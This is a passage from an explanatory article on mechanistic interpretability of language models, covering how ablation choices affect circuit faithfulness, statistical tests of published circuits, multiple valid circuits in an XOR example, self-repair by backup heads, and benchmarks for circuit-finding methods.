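$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{0.5}\right) = \frac{0.75+2}{2} \approx 138\%$$

The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt, but you can't see this from either average. The real circuit has the same problem. Miller and colleagues found that its scores varied widely between prompts, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

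Some of these ablations may simply be wrong. According to Miller and colleagues, two of the choices have a right answer: researchers should test a circuit made of connections by ablating connections, and should take token positions into account if the circuit specifies them. The choice of replacement value is harder to settle, as they show with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input of a given length. Patching in that connection's value from another input changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing the value with zeros, however, removes the position information and breaks the program.

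Both results are correct, but they measure different things. In name completion, mean ablation preserves whatever the prompts have in common, including the information that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit explains which name the model predicts. Zero ablation removes that shared information, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model predict a name at all. A score of 87% is therefore clear only if the reader knows what the ablation removed.

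### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on that prompt.
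- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should change the circuit's score more than removing a connection that was added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits, including one that predicts the next variable name in a Python docstring, the text that documents a function:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled from written programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
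| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The tests are very strict. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit and the model outscore each other but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scores 1% below the model on every prompt would fail. Failing the minimality test matters more in practice. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name-completion circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making either less faithful. On the equivalence and independence tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the data didn't show a violation. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss violations.

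The name-completion and greater-than circuits are more faithful to the model than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This makes it very unlikely that researchers picked these components by chance, even though the circuits include unnecessary parts and leave out some of the mechanism.

Shi and colleagues also found that ablating either of these two circuits did more damage than ablating the whole model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts. This did not happen with zero ablation. A large drop after removing a circuit can therefore partly reflect the choice of corrupted prompts.

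None of these tests checks whether a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including name completion, arithmetic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used two automated methods that estimate the importance of every head and MLP layer without patching each one separately. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than removing another task's circuit did, by only 0.7 percentage points with one method and by 5.4 points with the other.

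The circuits overlap so much because they consist largely of the same MLP layers. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP layers make up more than 90% of the components that one method selects. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single MLP neurons instead of whole layers, the circuits became specific to their tasks but varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit.

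This doesn't contradict the description of name movers or S-inhibition heads, since Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their circuit, but it makes overlap between circuits harder to interpret. The 25 heads that Merullo and colleagues found in both name completion and the colour task could include general-purpose heads that matter for almost any task. Their experiment with redirected attention is better evidence of reuse, because they predicted how specific heads would affect others.

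The two automated methods also found different circuits for the same task. Of the components that at least one method chose, both chose only 23%. The circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

### Two algorithms that pass the same test

One explanation for such disagreement is that at least one of the methods is wrong. But two different circuits can both be right by the usual tests. Take a tiny network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. It should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR. The network has four neurons:

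- $u$ is 1 if either input is 1, or both;
- $v$ is 1 if both inputs are 1;
- $s$ is 1 if only $a$ is 1;
- $t$ is 1 if only $b$ is 1.

It calculates $u - v + s + t$ and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.75. Two circuits now compete to explain it. The circuit $\{u, v\}$ implements "at least one, but not both", and the circuit $\{s, t\}$ implements "only the first, or only the second". To test each circuit alone, set the other two neurons to zero:

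| $a, b$ | Full network | $u - v$ alone | $s + t$ alone | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits give the right output for every possible input. Mean ablation doesn't distinguish them either, since it adds 0.5 to every total without changing any answers. Removing either pair from the full network also changes no answers, so a test of necessity would suggest that neither pair matters.

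An automatic search could find either algorithm, depending on the order in which it tries the neurons. For example, a search might remove one neuron at a time and restore it only if an answer changes. If it tries them in the order $u, v, s, t$, it removes $u$ and $v$ and keeps $\{s, t\}$, but if it tries $s$ and $t$ first, it keeps $\{u, v\}$.

Patching the intact network reveals the second route, through $s$. We run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, but give $u$ the value it has when both inputs are 0. If $\{u, v\}$ were the whole mechanism, the output would change to 0, but it stays at 1 because $s$ is still on.

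Even a test of this kind can fail to single out one algorithm in a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data when run alone. They also proposed two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that responded to patching exactly as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had exact matches, 159 in total.

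Even a single circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations. One reason is that an interpretation depends on which activations are counted as "on". If a neuron's activation is the number of its two inputs that are on, a cutoff of 0.5 makes it detect "at least one", while a cutoff of 1.5 makes it detect "both". More than one cutoff can be consistent with the rest of the circuit.

The problem got worse in larger networks. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on more functions reduced the number, up to about four functions. This gives some hope that the problem is milder in language models, which have to fit far more than four functions into the same weights. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear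 at larger scale has to show why.

They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a model. For learning what the network actually computes, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, since that would reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

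*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies how language models continue a repeated sequence of random words, as induction heads do. The researchers ran an automated search on five Pythia models with different groups of words, from common to rare, repeating each search three times and finding 75 circuits in total. A circuit found with one group of words generally worked for the others, even though circuits for common and rare words contained different connections. This suggests that the models don't use separate mechanisms for common and rare words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups reproduced at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

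Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so the search itself causes some of the variation. As in the XOR example, the search removes connections one at a time, and small differences can determine which of two interchangeable connections it keeps. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the same tests detected the difference between these two mechanisms. The tests don't cover differences between token positions or between features within a component, so the model could still process the two kinds of word differently in those respects.

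Some evaluation methods hide this variation. Many studies select a few connections but keep every outgoing connection from the selected components when they run the circuit. In the Pythia experiments, keeping the extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible sets of connections grows so fast with model size that some very different sets must produce nearly the same output vector. If the right answer is ahead by a clear margin, the small difference between these vectors doesn't change the model's answer. The proof doesn't show that all these circuits correspond to algorithms a person could state, so requiring a readable algorithm might still rule many of them out.

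### When other components compensate

In the XOR example, $s$ and $t$ do the same thing whether or not $u$ and $v$ are present. In a language model, removing one component can also change what later components do. McGrath and colleagues called this self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the clearest example.

Self-repair distorts ablation results because the measured drop combines two effects:

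$$\text{measured drop} = \text{the component's own contribution} - \text{compensation by others}$$

Suppose a model's logit difference is 3.5, and one head contributes 2.0 of it directly. Two later heads normally contribute 0.1 each. Removing the first head raises their contributions by 0.9 and 0.7, so the logit difference falls by only 0.4, or 11%, although that head directly contributed 57% of it. Removing only the two later heads lowers the logit difference by 0.2, so they look unimportant too. Removing all three lowers it by 2.2.

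One remedy is to remove the head while holding every later component at its normal output. The logit difference then falls by the full 2.0. But this measures only the head's direct effect on the logits. A previous-token head affects the answer mainly through the induction heads that read its output, so it would look useless by this measure. Path patching can measure its effect through those heads, but other previous-token heads may supply the same information.

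Compensation can also come from something other than a backup, as with the copy suppression heads in GPT-2 small. Redundancy can also be present without an ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B by Dutta and colleagues, in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning, each collecting it from a different part of the text.

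Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair might also keep a model's performance steady when heads change roles during training, but they didn't test this. One could ablate L4H6 in Pythia-160M shortly before it stops acting as a name mover. If the heads that later take over already compensate for its removal, that would support the idea.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark can test circuit-finding methods on models whose circuits are known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends one such benchmark, InterpBench, and trains a separate network to predict the circuits of models it hasn't seen. It also shows that the effect of changing one path into a component can depend on the input from another path, which is a problem for methods that score each connection on its own. The paper's results are preliminary.

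Other benchmarks use ordinary models, for which nobody knows the complete correct circuit. The 2025 benchmark MIB ranks methods by two measures derived from faithfulness, so its rankings may depend on the type of ablation used, as the scores did in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

A method can also find the right components without explaining what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) argues that existing circuit benchmarks test only whether a method locates the components, and it introduces a benchmark for explanations written by AI agents. The benchmark uses models from InterpBench instead of famous circuits such as name completion. This reduces the risk that an agent has memorised the published explanation, a problem the paper cites from other recent research.

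However, known circuits are an easier test than ordinary language models. In Shi and colleagues' study, the two compiled circuits passed all three tests, but none of the four circuits from trained transformers did. A method that recovers a compiled program perfectly may work less well on a trained model that has backup heads and several ways of computing the same answer.
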